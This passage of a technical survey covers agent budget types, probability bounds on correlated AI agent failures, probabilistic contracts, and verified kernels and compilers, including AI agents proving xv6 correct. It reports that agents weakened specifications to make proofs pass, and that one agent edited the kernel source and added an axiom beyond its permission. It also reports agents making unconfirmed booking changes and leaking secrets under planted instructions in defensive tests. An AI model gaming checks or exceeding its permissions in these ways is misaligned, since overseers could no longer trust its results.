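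To test the type, Khan reproduced a common error. Three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units, and each made a call that used 23. In a Python version without a lock, all three checked the budget before any of them recorded what it had used, so together they used 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, for the same reason that the two withdrawals overdraw the account. Three attempts to write the same mistake in Rust failed to compile, because each either used a budget that the program had already given away or tried to copy one.

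A Python version with a correct lock also stayed under the cap in all 30 trials, and was less wasteful. Each call had to reserve 31 units to be safe. With the lock, one sub-agent could reserve 31 of the 60 units and proceed. The Rust version split the 60 units equally among three sub-agents, so each got 20 and none could start. When the cap was 100, the Rust version gave each 33 and all three finished. The advantage of the affine type is that staying under the cap doesn't depend on a programmer remembering the lock. That matters most when many people write the agents, but most of the affected software is in Python, which has no affine types.

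The types also don't establish what a call will cost. Khan's program estimates the cost and checks the cap at runtime, and by default it reserves four to six times the actual cost. Spending can still exceed the cap with reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit may not cover. Asking the agent for an estimate is no safer, since *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents' single estimates of their own costs are systematically optimistic.

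*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces budgets in Python at run time. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 units could hand over −50 and keep 150. Correct subtraction therefore doesn't enforce a budget unless the library also rejects negative allowances.

Concordat also controls which tools an agent can use at each stage. In Sikaroudi's tests on airline customer service, simulated customers resisted giving the explicit "yes" that the airline required before any change. A standard agent using GPT-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks, and the Concordat agent made none. But the "yes" works like the manager's approval. It unlocks every tool that changes a booking until the customer's next message, and the protocol does not use it up after one change.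 An affine permission for one described change would fix this.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses types to track what an agent's code can reach rather than how often it acts. The agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly. Each function's type lists the files, network connections and other resources it can use. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent can process the contents only with functions that can't use any of those resources. A program that reads a secret in one step and sends it out in a later one therefore fails to compile, even though the agent is allowed to read files and use the network. The wrapper stays on between turns of a conversation.

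In tests, two models each attempted 131 tasks, many with hidden malicious instructions. Neither model leaked a secret with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The guarantee does not cover information that leaks through timing, or what an outside program does once the agent has started it. Because these types don't count operations, an agent with network access can send any number of ordinary messages.

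### Uses that the count misses

Every count depends on what the programmer declares to be one use. Sending a message to a mailing list uses the channel once but may reach a thousand people. If two channels lead to the same person, two functions each limited to three messages can send that person six, and the checker will accept both because it treats the channels as separate resources. A program outside the type system can also spend from the same account without reducing the typed budget. The bound on the account then depends on an assumption about that program, which somebody has to establish separately.

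Budgeting for harm is even harder. Adding probabilities of failure always gives a safe upper bound, but two actions together can cause more harm than the sum of their separate harms, as in the earlier example of reading payroll records and emailing outsiders.

Suppose leaking the salaries counts as 100 units of harm and the agent's budget is 99. If each action uses 50 units, the budget rules out the leak, but it also rules out two harmless emails. If reading payroll uses 100 and an email uses 0, the agent can send any number of emails but can never read payroll. Any two fixed amounts that block the leak must add up to more than 99, so at least one action uses more than 49.5, and the agent can't perform that action twice even when it is harmless.

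## Adding up probabilities of failure

Engineers often can't prove that an action will succeed, but they may be able to certify that it fails with probability at most *e*. Suppose 1,000 actions each have such a certificate, with *e* = 0.001. If each action fails with exactly that probability, independently of the others, all of them succeed in about 37% of runs (0.999^1000), and at least one fails in the other 63%.

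### The union bound

The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. For 1,000 actions that each fail with probability 0.001, the sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 1%, the average failure probability can be at most 0.00001. Assuming independence would raise that limit only to 0.00001005, so the assumption is hardly worth making for small totals.

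Such a low rate is hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that an action fails at most once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without failure.

If each of the original 1,000 actions fails with probability 0.001 but the failures aren't independent, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if all the actions fail in the same runs, and 100% if exactly one action fails in every run and is equally likely to be any of them.

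### Certificates that hold after earlier actions

The union bound adds up each action's probability of failure at its place in the actual sequence. That probability may be very different from a failure rate measured on typical states.

Suppose 0.1% of a bank's accounts hold less than 60 dollars, 50% hold from 60 to 119 dollars, and the rest hold more. An unchecked 60-dollar withdrawal from a randomly chosen account has a 0.1% chance of overdrawing it, so the bank certifies withdrawals at that rate. If a random customer makes two withdrawals in a row, adding the certified rates gives a 0.2% chance of an overdraft. But two withdrawals overdraw every account that started below 120 dollars, so the true probability is 50.1%. The certified rate assumes the balance of a randomly chosen account, but the second withdrawal starts from a balance that the first has already reduced by 60 dollars.

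The chain rule of probability shows what each certificate has to cover. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the events that three actions succeed, then

P(all succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × P(S₃ given S₁ and S₂).

The probability that every action succeeds is exactly the product of each action's probability of success given that all earlier actions succeeded. If each of n actions fails with probability at most e under that condition, they all succeed with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ, whether or not they are independent. In the bank example, the second withdrawal fails in about half of the cases where the first succeeds, so the chance that both succeed is 0.999 × 0.4995, or about 49.9%. An agent that chooses its actions as it goes can reach many different histories, so the safest certificate is one that holds after each of them.

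*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule to a care-home robot controlled by a language model. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies. The second checks whether the robot is certified for the conditions in the building, and the third controls its movements. The probability that the robot is safe is the first layer's probability of success, times the second's given that the first succeeds, times the third's given that both succeed.

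They regard estimating these conditional rates as an open problem. Each step of a language model depends on the text before it, so the steps are not the independent samples that standard statistical bounds require. Engineers also have to remeasure the rates whenever the model changes.

### What separate success rates can guarantee

If engineers know only each component's overall success rate, the *Fréchet bounds* give the full range of possibilities. For m components with success rates p₁ to pₘ,

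max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

The lower bound is the union bound restated in terms of success. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of four components that each succeed 75% of the time. If they were independent, all four would succeed in about 32% of runs, but the lower bound is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. This worst case occurs if each component fails in a different quarter of the runs, so that all four never succeed together. For m components, the lower bound is zero whenever the average success rate is 1 − 1/m or less, which is 99.9% for 1,000 components.

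### Chains and backups

Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of tasks. How often they fail together affects two outcomes:

| | Both succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never fail together | 80% | 0% |
| Independent | 81% | 1% |
| Always fail together | 90% | 10% |

With these rates, the probability that both succeed is always 80% plus the probability that both fail. *Positive dependence*, where failures coincide more often than if they were independent, therefore raises both probabilities.

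Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of tasks and tend to fail on the same ones. If they work in a chain, where both must succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 81%, which is too low and so errs on the safe side. If one agent is a backup for the other, multiplying their failure rates predicts that both fail on 1% of tasks, when the truth could be 10%.

The two cases are easy to confuse. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that multiplying the agents' reliabilities underestimates the reliability of a two-agent chain under positive dependence, so the estimate is cautious. Yet in one of their registered hypotheses they call the same estimate "anti-conservative", which means it errs on the unsafe side.

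### How often AI agents fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this dependence by running 18,000 missions in which agent A handed its work to agent B. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code scored every result, so no AI judge could introduce errors. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

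Agent A always ran Mistral Small 24B. Agent B ran the same model in 6,000 missions, Ministral 8B from the same vendor in another 6,000, and Gemma 3 12B from a different vendor in the rest.

| Agent B's model | A failed | B failed | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
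| Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

If the two members of the same-model pair failed independently, both would fail on 14.6% of missions and both would succeed on 38%. The actual figures were 36.3% and 59.7%, so multiplying the probabilities greatly underestimates how often the pair works when both members are needed and how often it fails when one is a backup for the other.

The chain rule gives the correct success rate for the chain. B failed on 92% of the missions that A failed, but on only 1.4% of those that A passed. Multiplying A's 60.6% success rate by B's 98.6% success rate on the missions that A passed gives 59.7%.

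Some of B's failures may have been A's errors passed along. In a secondary experiment, three agents worked on the same mission without seeing one another's output, and a majority vote decided the result. Two agents running the same model still failed together on about 83% of the missions where either failed, compared with about 64% for the pair with models from different vendors. Sharing a model therefore increases the overlap, but the overlap is large even between different models, probably because some missions are hard for every model.

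Taking a majority vote among such agents improves reliability only a little. If each agent succeeds 61% of the time and failures are independent, the vote fails on 34% of missions. With failures as dependent as the experiment found, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that it fails on about 37%, barely better than the 39% for one agent.

The researchers had also predicted that changing the vendor would reduce the dependence further, but found no consistent effect. The table misleadingly shows more overlap for the cross-vendor pair than for the same-vendor pair, because Ministral 8B is a weaker model that failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma. The odds ratio, which divides the odds that B fails after A fails by the odds that B fails after A succeeds, is less sensitive to such differences. It was about 784 for the same model, 131 for the same vendor and 107 for different vendors,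 and the gap between the last two could be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they decided to emphasize this measure after seeing the results. They also tried only one substitute model from each vendor, so the null result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

The 90% figure may not apply to other models or tasks. Mistral Small 24B failed nearly 40% of these missions, and much stronger models may fail together more or less often. All the missions came from two fields, and the campaign took about four hours on one day.

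An agent's failure rate depends on its partner. Mistral Small 24B, in B's role, failed on 37.2% of missions when a copy of itself was in A's role and on 5.9% when Grok 4.5 was. But on the missions that A passed, B failed more often after Grok (4.3%) than after the copy (1.4%), perhaps because Grok also passes harder missions. Replacing the first agent can therefore invalidate the second agent's certificate, even one that is conditional on the first agent's success.

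### Raising the guaranteed floor

Measuring how often components succeed together can give a higher lower bound on the chance that all of them succeed than the Fréchet bounds do. Suppose three components each succeed in 60% of runs, and let r be the probability that all three succeed. The Fréchet lower bound on r, which uses only the separate success rates, is 0. Now suppose measurements show that each pair succeeds together in 46.5% of runs. The probability that component 1 succeeds along with at least one of the others is then 0.465 + 0.465 − r. This can't exceed component 1's own success rate of 0.6, so r is at least 0.33.

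With more components, a linear program can do this calculation. Four components have 16 patterns of success and failure. The program finds the lowest chance that all four succeed, over every assignment of probabilities to those patterns that fits the measurements. To allow for sampling error, Bhardwaj and colleagues put a confidence interval around each measured rate, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true rates with at least 95% confidence.

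A separate experiment tested this on 717 missions with four agents running the same model. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a certified lower bound of 0.2455. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 0.4116.

All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. A standard 95% lower bound on that rate is about 50%, so direct counting gives a better certificate here. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend direct counting whenever the whole system has been run. Their program is useful when testers have run only smaller groups together, but its size doubles with each added component, so it is too large to solve for fifty components.

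Bensalem and colleagues present an upper bound on the probability that a system is safe as a tighter lower bound. They start with the Fréchet lower bound and add the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, always together, the Fréchet bound is 0.7 and the three pairs add 0.3. The formula therefore gives 100%, but the system is safe only 90% of the time.

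Another approach is to fit a statistical model of the dependence and calculate a floor from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose separate and pairwise success rates matched a common model exactly, but all three succeeded together less often than the model implied. The model's floor should have been below the true value in 95% of simulations. It was below the true value in 36% of simulations with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data brought the floor closer to the model's success rate, which was too high.

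If operators monitoring a live system stop testing as soon as the results look good, an ordinary confidence bound is no longer valid. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a betting test to avoid this problem. To certify a success rate above 80%, the operator can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. At a success rate of exactly 80%, the score doesn't change on average, since 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. The operator issues the certificate if the score ever reaches 20, which happens after 26 runs if none of them fail. A system whose chance of success never exceeds 80%, given everything that has happened so far, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score. The test is valid even if the components or the runs are not independent.

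### Probabilistic assume-guarantee rules

All these methods require running at least part of the combined system. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues instead prove probability bounds from models of the components. They write `⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q` to mean that whenever M is part of a system in which A holds with probability at least p, G holds with probability at least q.

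In their example, a controller should warn a device before shutting it down, but omits the warning 20% of the time. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and does so 90% of the time without one. Let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown" and G be "the device never fails". The rule is:

from `⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩≥0.8` and `⟨A⟩≥0.8 M₂ ⟨G⟩≥0.98`, infer `⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩≥0.98`.

A failure requires a missing warning, which has probability at most 0.2, followed by a bad shutdown, which then has probability at most 0.1. The probability of failure is therefore at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The resulting guarantee of at least 98% can exceed the assumed 80% chance of a warning because the device's contract also covers runs without a warning. A certificate that covered only runs with a warning would guarantee only 80%.

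The models contain random events, such as the missing warning, and choices with no known probability, such as which component acts next. An *adversary* is any rule for making those choices, and the rule may depend on the whole history of the run. The assumption that the controller gives the warning with probability at least 0.8 must hold under every adversary, not just on average over typical runs. If some order of events made the controller omit 30% of its warnings, the device could fail 3% of the time.

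Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on a protocol that lets several processes agree on a value. For one version with three processes, checking the whole system took almost 22 hours, while the compositional method took about six minutes and gave the same error probability. For a larger version with about two billion states, checking the whole system ran out of memory, while the compositional method finished in under eight minutes. The method gave a much looser bound for a network-configuration protocol, putting the error probability at no more than 0.000009 when the true figure was about 0.00000000095.

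A separate rule, the one used for independent backups, covers components that have no events in common. If G₁ holds with probability at least p and G₂ with probability at least q, then at least one of them holds with probability at least p + q − pq. The rule doesn't apply to the agents in the majority vote because they all receive the same mission, even though they never communicate. An engineer who left the mission out of the model could apply the rule and get a false guarantee.

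These rules cover safety properties. *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) extends the approach to liveness and expected costs, with the added condition that every component keeps taking steps. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends compositional reasoning to models with unknown parameters, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) extends it to models with uncertainty.

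### Contracts with random inputs

A customer may want a part that works 90% of the time under stated conditions. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) adds a probability distribution over some of the component's inputs to an ordinary contract. A component satisfies the contract at level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the component meets its guarantee whatever the remaining inputs are.

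Two components that satisfy their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂ together satisfy the combined contract at level β₁ × β₂, so two components at 90% give 81%. Delahaye and Caillaud allow this only if the components share no random inputs and neither controls the other's. The combined contract also treats the two sets of random inputs as independent.

Later theories cover more kinds of system. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers availability as well as reliability. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (Hampus and Nyberg) allows continuous time and continuous quantities, and uses automatic emergency braking as its example.

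The restrictions on random inputs would have prevented the bank's mistake. Its certificate treats the account balance as random, but the first withdrawal determines the balance for the second, so the two contracts can't be combined. The bank could instead require the contract to hold for every possible balance. An unchecked withdrawal would satisfy it only at level 0, because some balances are below 60 dollars. A withdrawal that checks the balance first would satisfy it at level 1, as long as nothing else changes the balance between the check and the withdrawal.

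## Linking separately verified software layers

A proof about a C program usually assumes that the compiler translates the program faithfully, that the operating system keeps other programs out of its memory, and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Different teams have verified compilers, operating systems and processors, so their proofs could in principle replace these assumptions, but only if each team proved what the proof about the layer above assumes. Several attempts to join such proofs uncovered bugs that the separate proofs had missed.

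### Certified layers in CertiKOS

CertiKOS is a family of verified kernels from Yale University. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Gu, Koenig and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, describe how they built theirs as a stack of *certified layers*. Each layer is a triple (L₁, M, L₂) with a machine-checked proof that the module M, running on the interface L₁, implements the interface L₂. An interface here is a set of operations and the state they act on, with a mathematical description of both. The proof has to establish that, for every program P written for L₂,

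P and M running together on L₁ do only what P could do running on L₂.

The author of P can therefore treat L₂ as a real machine and never look at M.

For example, one module manages the queues of threads waiting for the processor. The C code stores each queue as a chain of records, each pointing to the previous and next ones, and removing the first thread takes several pointer updates. In L₂, a queue is just a list, and the operation removes its first element. Because the two descriptions differ so much, Gu and colleagues put another specification between them, which follows the C code closely but uses array positions instead of pointers. They can then prove separately that the code matches the middle specification and that the middle specification matches the list.

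Two rules build larger layers from smaller ones:

- Vertical composition: if M implements L₂ on L₁, and N implements L₃ on L₂, then M and N together implement L₃ on L₁.
- Horizontal composition: if M implements L₂ on L₁, and N implements L₃ on the same L₁, then M and N together implement L₂ and L₃ side by side, as long as both proofs relate the computer's memory to the abstract state in the same way.

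The vertical rule resembles Hoare's rule for two steps in sequence, with L₂ as the intermediate assertion. The condition in the horizontal rule excludes modules whose views of the same memory conflict. Suppose the queue module M₁ is used alongside a module M₂ that uses the same "next" pointers to link free records. Each module is correct when its clients use only that module. But even without concurrency, if a program uses M₂ to free a record that is still in a queue, the queue then continues into the free records, and M₁ may later return a thread that no longer exists.

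The horizontal rule cannot link M₁ and M₂ because M₁'s proof interprets the records as queues and M₂'s proof interprets them as a free list. Gu and colleagues give two remedies, which are to build M₂ on top of the queue interface, so that it can change the records only through queue operations, or to put M₂ underneath and change the queue interface to account for it. Programs above the queue layer can also no longer access the records directly, since they could otherwise break a queue even without M₂. Unlike rely conditions, these layers prevent the interference.

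### Deep specifications

Whoever writes P can ignore M only if L₂ covers everything about M that P could observe. Gu and colleagues call a specification *deep* if any two implementations of it behave the same way in every program that uses them.

A partial-correctness contract usually fails this test. For example, a factorial function that loops forever satisfies the same Hoare triple as one that returns the right number. If a program calls the function and then prints a message, the triple is not enough to prove that the message will appear. Proving that would require reading the function's code, and the proof would then depend on that particular implementation.

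Most of the deep specifications in CertiKOS are deterministic: they fix a single outcome for each input and state. In the earlier bank example, this favors the user over the supplier. The postcondition b ≥ n − 61 is not deep, because it allows withdrawals with or without a one-dollar fee, and a customer can tell the difference. A deep specification would have to fix the fee, leaving the supplier free to change only what no program can detect, such as how the routine stores its data.

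The largest kernel in the 2015 paper has 37 layers and can start a version of Linux as a guest. Developing it took less than one person-year, which suggests that small layers made the proofs much easier. A later version runs on several processor cores and uses many separate locks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) point out in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that this version's hardware model still omits devices that write to memory directly and the circuit that looks up memory addresses while the kernel may be changing them.

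CertiKOS's theorem covers every program P but does not establish that any particular P is correct. The DeepSpec project, which researchers at Princeton, Yale, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania began in 2016, set out to join verified tools from different groups into longer chains. For each specification in such a chain, one group proves that its code meets the specification, and another group assumes the specification in its own proof. Mansky and colleagues built one link by connecting a Princeton tool for verifying C programs to CertiKOS's specifications of system calls, the operations through which a program asks the kernel for a service. The two tools described input and output differently, so connecting them required a separate proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that the connection covers only sequential programs that read from and write to the console.

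### A compiler proof that stopped at the file

Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does only what the source program could do. It compiles in a series of passes, each with its own proof. The proofs combine easily because if the output of each pass does only what its input could do, the same is true of the whole series.

CompCert's original theorem applied only to complete programs that the compiler translated in one piece. In practice, programmers compile files separately and then link them with one another and with libraries. CompCert could be used this way, but the theorem did not cover the linked program.

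Kang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, extended CompCert's correctness proof to files compiled separately. Of the 19 passes in CompCert 2.4, 13 treat each file independently, so compiling the files and then linking them gives the same result as linking them first, and the old proofs still apply. The other six need information about the rest of the program, and four of them use it to decide which code changes are safe. For these four, Kang and colleagues had to prove that the analysis is *monotone*, meaning that its results for part of a program may be less precise but must remain true when the rest is linked in.

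One analysis in CompCert 2.4 failed on a program split across two files. The first file contains a variable x and mentions a constant pointer that another file may define. The program sets x to 1, writes 0 through the pointer, and prints x + x. The second file defines the pointer as the address of x, so the program should print 0, but the compiled program printed 2.

The analysis had found no value for the pointer in the first file, so it treated the pointer as having none and ruled out the possibility that writing through it could change x. The compiler then replaced x + x with 2. The original proof was correct because, in a complete program, a constant that no file defines has no value. Linking a second file invalidated the assumption that the pointer had no value. The developers fixed the bug by making the analysis ignore the word "const" on variables that another file may define.

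The second bug was a false axiom. CompCert turns some operations on 64-bit integers into calls to helper functions, and an axiom in its proof assumed that the program being compiled did not define functions with the same names. The compiler never checked this. If a program defined its own version of the conversion helper that always returned 3, converting 5.0 to an integer gave 3. The C standard reserves such names for the compiler, so this output was legal, but the theorem depended on a false statement. Kang and colleagues found the bug because the axiom was too weak for the new proof, and the developers replaced the axiom with a verified check.

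### What compiled code may be linked with

The new theorem covers only files that CompCert itself compiles, possibly with different optimizations for each. Other researchers have proved stronger results, also under the name "compositional compiler correctness". Patterson and Ahmed (2019), in *The Next 700 Compiler Correctness Theorems*, compare them by asking what code each theorem lets a programmer link with:

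| The compiled code may be linked with | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CompCert before version 2.7 |
| Output of the same compiler | SepCompCert, the version by Kang and colleagues |
| Output of another compiler for the same language | Pilsner, for a small functional language |
| Code from a different language that can express no more than the source language | Compositional CompCert; CompCertX, the compiler for CertiKOS |
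| Code that does things the source language can't express | A multi-language method by Perconti and Ahmed |

Patterson and Ahmed concede that the placing is imperfect, and CompCertX in particular could go further in either direction.

They also find that these theorems share a common form. Let e be a source component, C(e) its compiled version and t the machine code linked with C(e). The theorem has to establish that t linked with C(e) does only what e could do when linked with some code s equivalent to t. When the same compiler produced t, its source file can serve as s. If somebody wrote t by hand in assembly, there may be no equivalent C code. The theorem then has to define what it means to link C with assembly, which makes it harder to state and prove.

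Greater freedom in linking has so far meant more work. Kang and colleagues needed less than two person-months and made CompCert's proof 2–3% longer. "Compositional CompCert" reports that adapting the passes took about ten person-months and more than doubled the size of each, with the front end and three optimizations left out. Pilsner took several person-years. CompCertX links C with assembly, but it generally doesn't let one function change data in another function's part of the stack, where functions keep temporary data. This restriction is acceptable for the CertiKOS kernel but not for C programs in general.

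CompCert adopted the modest theorem in version 2.7. That theorem is enough for a programmer who compiles every file with CompCert. But a kernel always contains some assembly code, so its developers need one of the stronger theorems or a way to avoid relying on the compiler. Even the original theorem was useful outside its formal scope. Patterson and Ahmed cite a 2011 study that found no wrong translations in the verified part of CompCert but many in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

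### seL4 from specification to binary

The developers of seL4 verified the kernel in C and later extended the proof to the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that it provides only basic services such as scheduling, memory protection and communication. Its proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, each of which refines the one before:

1. an abstract specification of what each system call does;
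2. an executable specification that adds data structures and algorithms;
3. the C code;
4. the binary.

Refinement is transitive, so a safety property of the abstract specification also holds for the binary. McLean showed that refinement does not automatically preserve secrecy, so the seL4 researchers removed the choices the abstract specification had left open before proving that the kernel keeps information confidential.

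In their 2009 paper on seL4, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof down to the C code had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Around 11 of these went into seL4 itself, and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

That proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, startup code, cache management, and hardware were all correct. Extending the proof to the binary later removed the assumption about the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that the verified kernel is also restricted to a single processor core, checks for interrupts at only a few points, and assumes that address translation follows certain rules. Its proof also excludes *direct memory access*, in which a device such as a disk controller reads and writes memory without going through the processor. If a faulty driver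 caused such a device to overwrite the kernel, the theorem would no longer apply. Engineers therefore have to trust these devices or use extra hardware to confine them.

A correct kernel also doesn't make the programs above it correct. Suppose seL4 runs the two withdrawal programs and gives both access to the memory that holds the balance. The kernel can carry out every instruction as specified, and the account can still end at minus 20. In a US defense program, seL4's isolation proofs ensured that untrusted components on an autonomous helicopter could not interfere with critical ones. Such a system still needs proofs that the access rights handed out at startup match the intended separation, that each critical component does its job, and that the messages the components may exchange cannot cause harm.

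### Verifying xv6 with AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. It runs on several cores, can switch tasks in the middle of kernel code, and has a file system meant to survive power failures. The hardware model includes direct memory access, which seL4's proof excludes.

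The two researchers planned the proof and designed the main abstractions, while AI agents running in Claude Code wrote the proofs and most of the intermediate specifications. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), including about 330,000 generated by tools. About 725,000 lines are specific to the kernel, or 109 per line of kernel code, compared with about 23 per line of C in seL4. The two theorems differ too much for this comparison to measure efficiency, and an agent has little reason to write short proofs. The development shrank by about half when the researchers had an agent translate it into Lean, another proof assistant.

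The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. But almost any change to the source code moves addresses throughout the binary and breaks many proofs. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. An update typically took an agent 35 minutes, and the slowest took about 12 hours. Few human teams would accept that much repetitive repair, which helps explain why seL4's developers started from the C code.

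### Making callers and callees agree

Every kernel function in the xv6 proof has four files. The first three contain its specification, its machine instructions, and the proof that the instructions meet the specification. That proof takes as premises the specifications of any functions that the kernel function calls. The fourth, the *link file*, replaces each premise with the theorem proved about the called function. If the premise differs from what was proved, Rocq rejects the link. The chain of links ends at the first instruction the processor executes after power-on. The link files total 3,288 lines, compared with about 446,000 for the proofs of the functions.

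Early in the project, a single file held a function's specification, proof and dependencies. Agents changed specifications to make proofs easier, and sometimes weakened postconditions until they were useless. Separate files made clear what each agent was allowed to edit, and let several agents agree on the specifications between their parts and then work independently.

Links between functions don't catch every conflict. Two parts of xv6 wrote to the console, one for output from user programs and the other for the kernel's own messages. Each checked that the console device's buffer had room before writing to it. The agents proved each part correct on the assumption that it alone controlled the buffer. The conflict appeared when the researchers tried to combine the proofs, because the top-level theorem requires every shared resource to have one consistent owner. The bug was real, because if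 the buffer had room for one more byte, both parts could find the free space and then both write, just as both withdrawals could find the 100 dollars. The fix was to make both parts use the same lock.

Another proof failed because of a bug in a different function. An agent couldn't prove that xv6 allocates file records safely. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code, and on another it added a new axiom. The researchers caught the code change because the agent had no permission to change the official copy of xv6, and the axiom because an automatic report lists every axiom behind the top-level theorem. The bug was in the function that releases file records, which marked a record as free before it had finished using the record, so another process could claim it too early. The project found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, and two in the hardware model and its tools.

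### A crash-safety theorem about the wrong disk

The file system has to remain consistent even if the power fails at any moment. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that no work remained. The agent replied that crash safety was unfinished because its theorem was vacuous. Earlier agents had recorded this in a design document, but it was one bullet point in a long list of technical details, and the researchers had not read that far.

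The theorem assumed that after every restart, the disk contained a fresh copy of the original file system, when it should have assumed the disk contained whatever the crash had left behind. Rocq accepted the proof because the statement was true, but the statement didn't cover recovery from a crash, which was the purpose of the theorem.

The final version treats each period from power-on to power loss as one pass through a loop. The original disk satisfies an invariant, and every write to the disk preserves it, even one interrupted by a power failure, so each restart can begin from the disk as the previous one left it. Link files could not have revealed the earlier mistake, because all the functions can agree with one another even when the final theorem describes the wrong situation. People have to check the theorem's statement themselves. The statement of the most detailed theorem about xv6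 depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and more than 20,000 lines of the standard model of the processor.

### The slow search for specifications

According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of the work. Strengthening the specification of one system call can affect many files. When the agents tried to prove that typing `echo hello world` produces the right output, they found that the specifications of several system calls were too weak. They discovered these weaknesses one at a time, and each round of repairs took about an hour.

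The limit on the file system's log shows why the right specification can be hard to guess. The kernel writes a group of changes to a log before applying them, and each system call may add only a fixed number of disk blocks. The first specification counted every write. Writing the same block twice uses only one place in the log, so the count exceeded the limit even though the code was safe. The next version tracked which blocks a call had already written.

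This was still not enough for a call that follows a long path through many directories. If other processes delete those directories at the same time, the call may have to help clean up each one, and the number of directories has no useful bound. The call stays within its limit only because the deleting processes have already put the same blocks in the log. Whether a call stays within its limit therefore depends on what other calls have written, and the specification had to say so before the proof could succeed.

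The agents were good at proving clear specifications but poor at inventing abstractions. They described the file system in terms of individual bytes on the disk until the researchers made them introduce files and directories. They also struggled to decide which component should own which data. Reviewing designs before attempting full proofs helped. One agent spent about two days failing to adapt a proof to a more realistic memory model. After two other agents reviewed its design in about ten rounds over a few hours, it finished the proof in about two hours.

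### What the xv6 theorem does not cover

The theorem about console output covers the kernel together with several verified user programs, including the command shell. If the user types commands from a specified set, the console can show only the correct output or one of the listed error messages. If the user overwrites the shell, the guarantee about output no longer holds, but the kernel still maintains its own invariants. If the user runs an unverified program in a restricted mode, the theorem allows any output until the next restart, because the program might imitate the shell's prompt.

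All of this concerns safety, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem. The researchers showed that theirs does print by running it. The specifications require every function to take *spinlocks* (locks on which a processor core waits in a loop) in a consistent order, which in practice prevents them from causing deadlock. But the top-level theorem doesn't state that deadlock is impossible or that every program eventually gets to run.

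The theorem also doesn't establish that one process's secrets can't leak to another. If the payroll and email agents ran as separate processes on xv6, the proof would not rule out salary data leaking through the kernel. Ruling that out would require proving a secrecy property such as McCullough's restrictiveness.

The proof also relies on its model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 tests to compare the model with an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies. Many concerned features that xv6 doesn't use, but some affected the proof. The original model's disk carried out requests in order, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. In the original model, a core's writes to memory were also immediately visible to every other core, but on the emulator a core sometimes read an old value after another core had written a new one. The researchers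 had to change the model in both cases and revise the affected proofs.

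## Failures at the boundary of verified code

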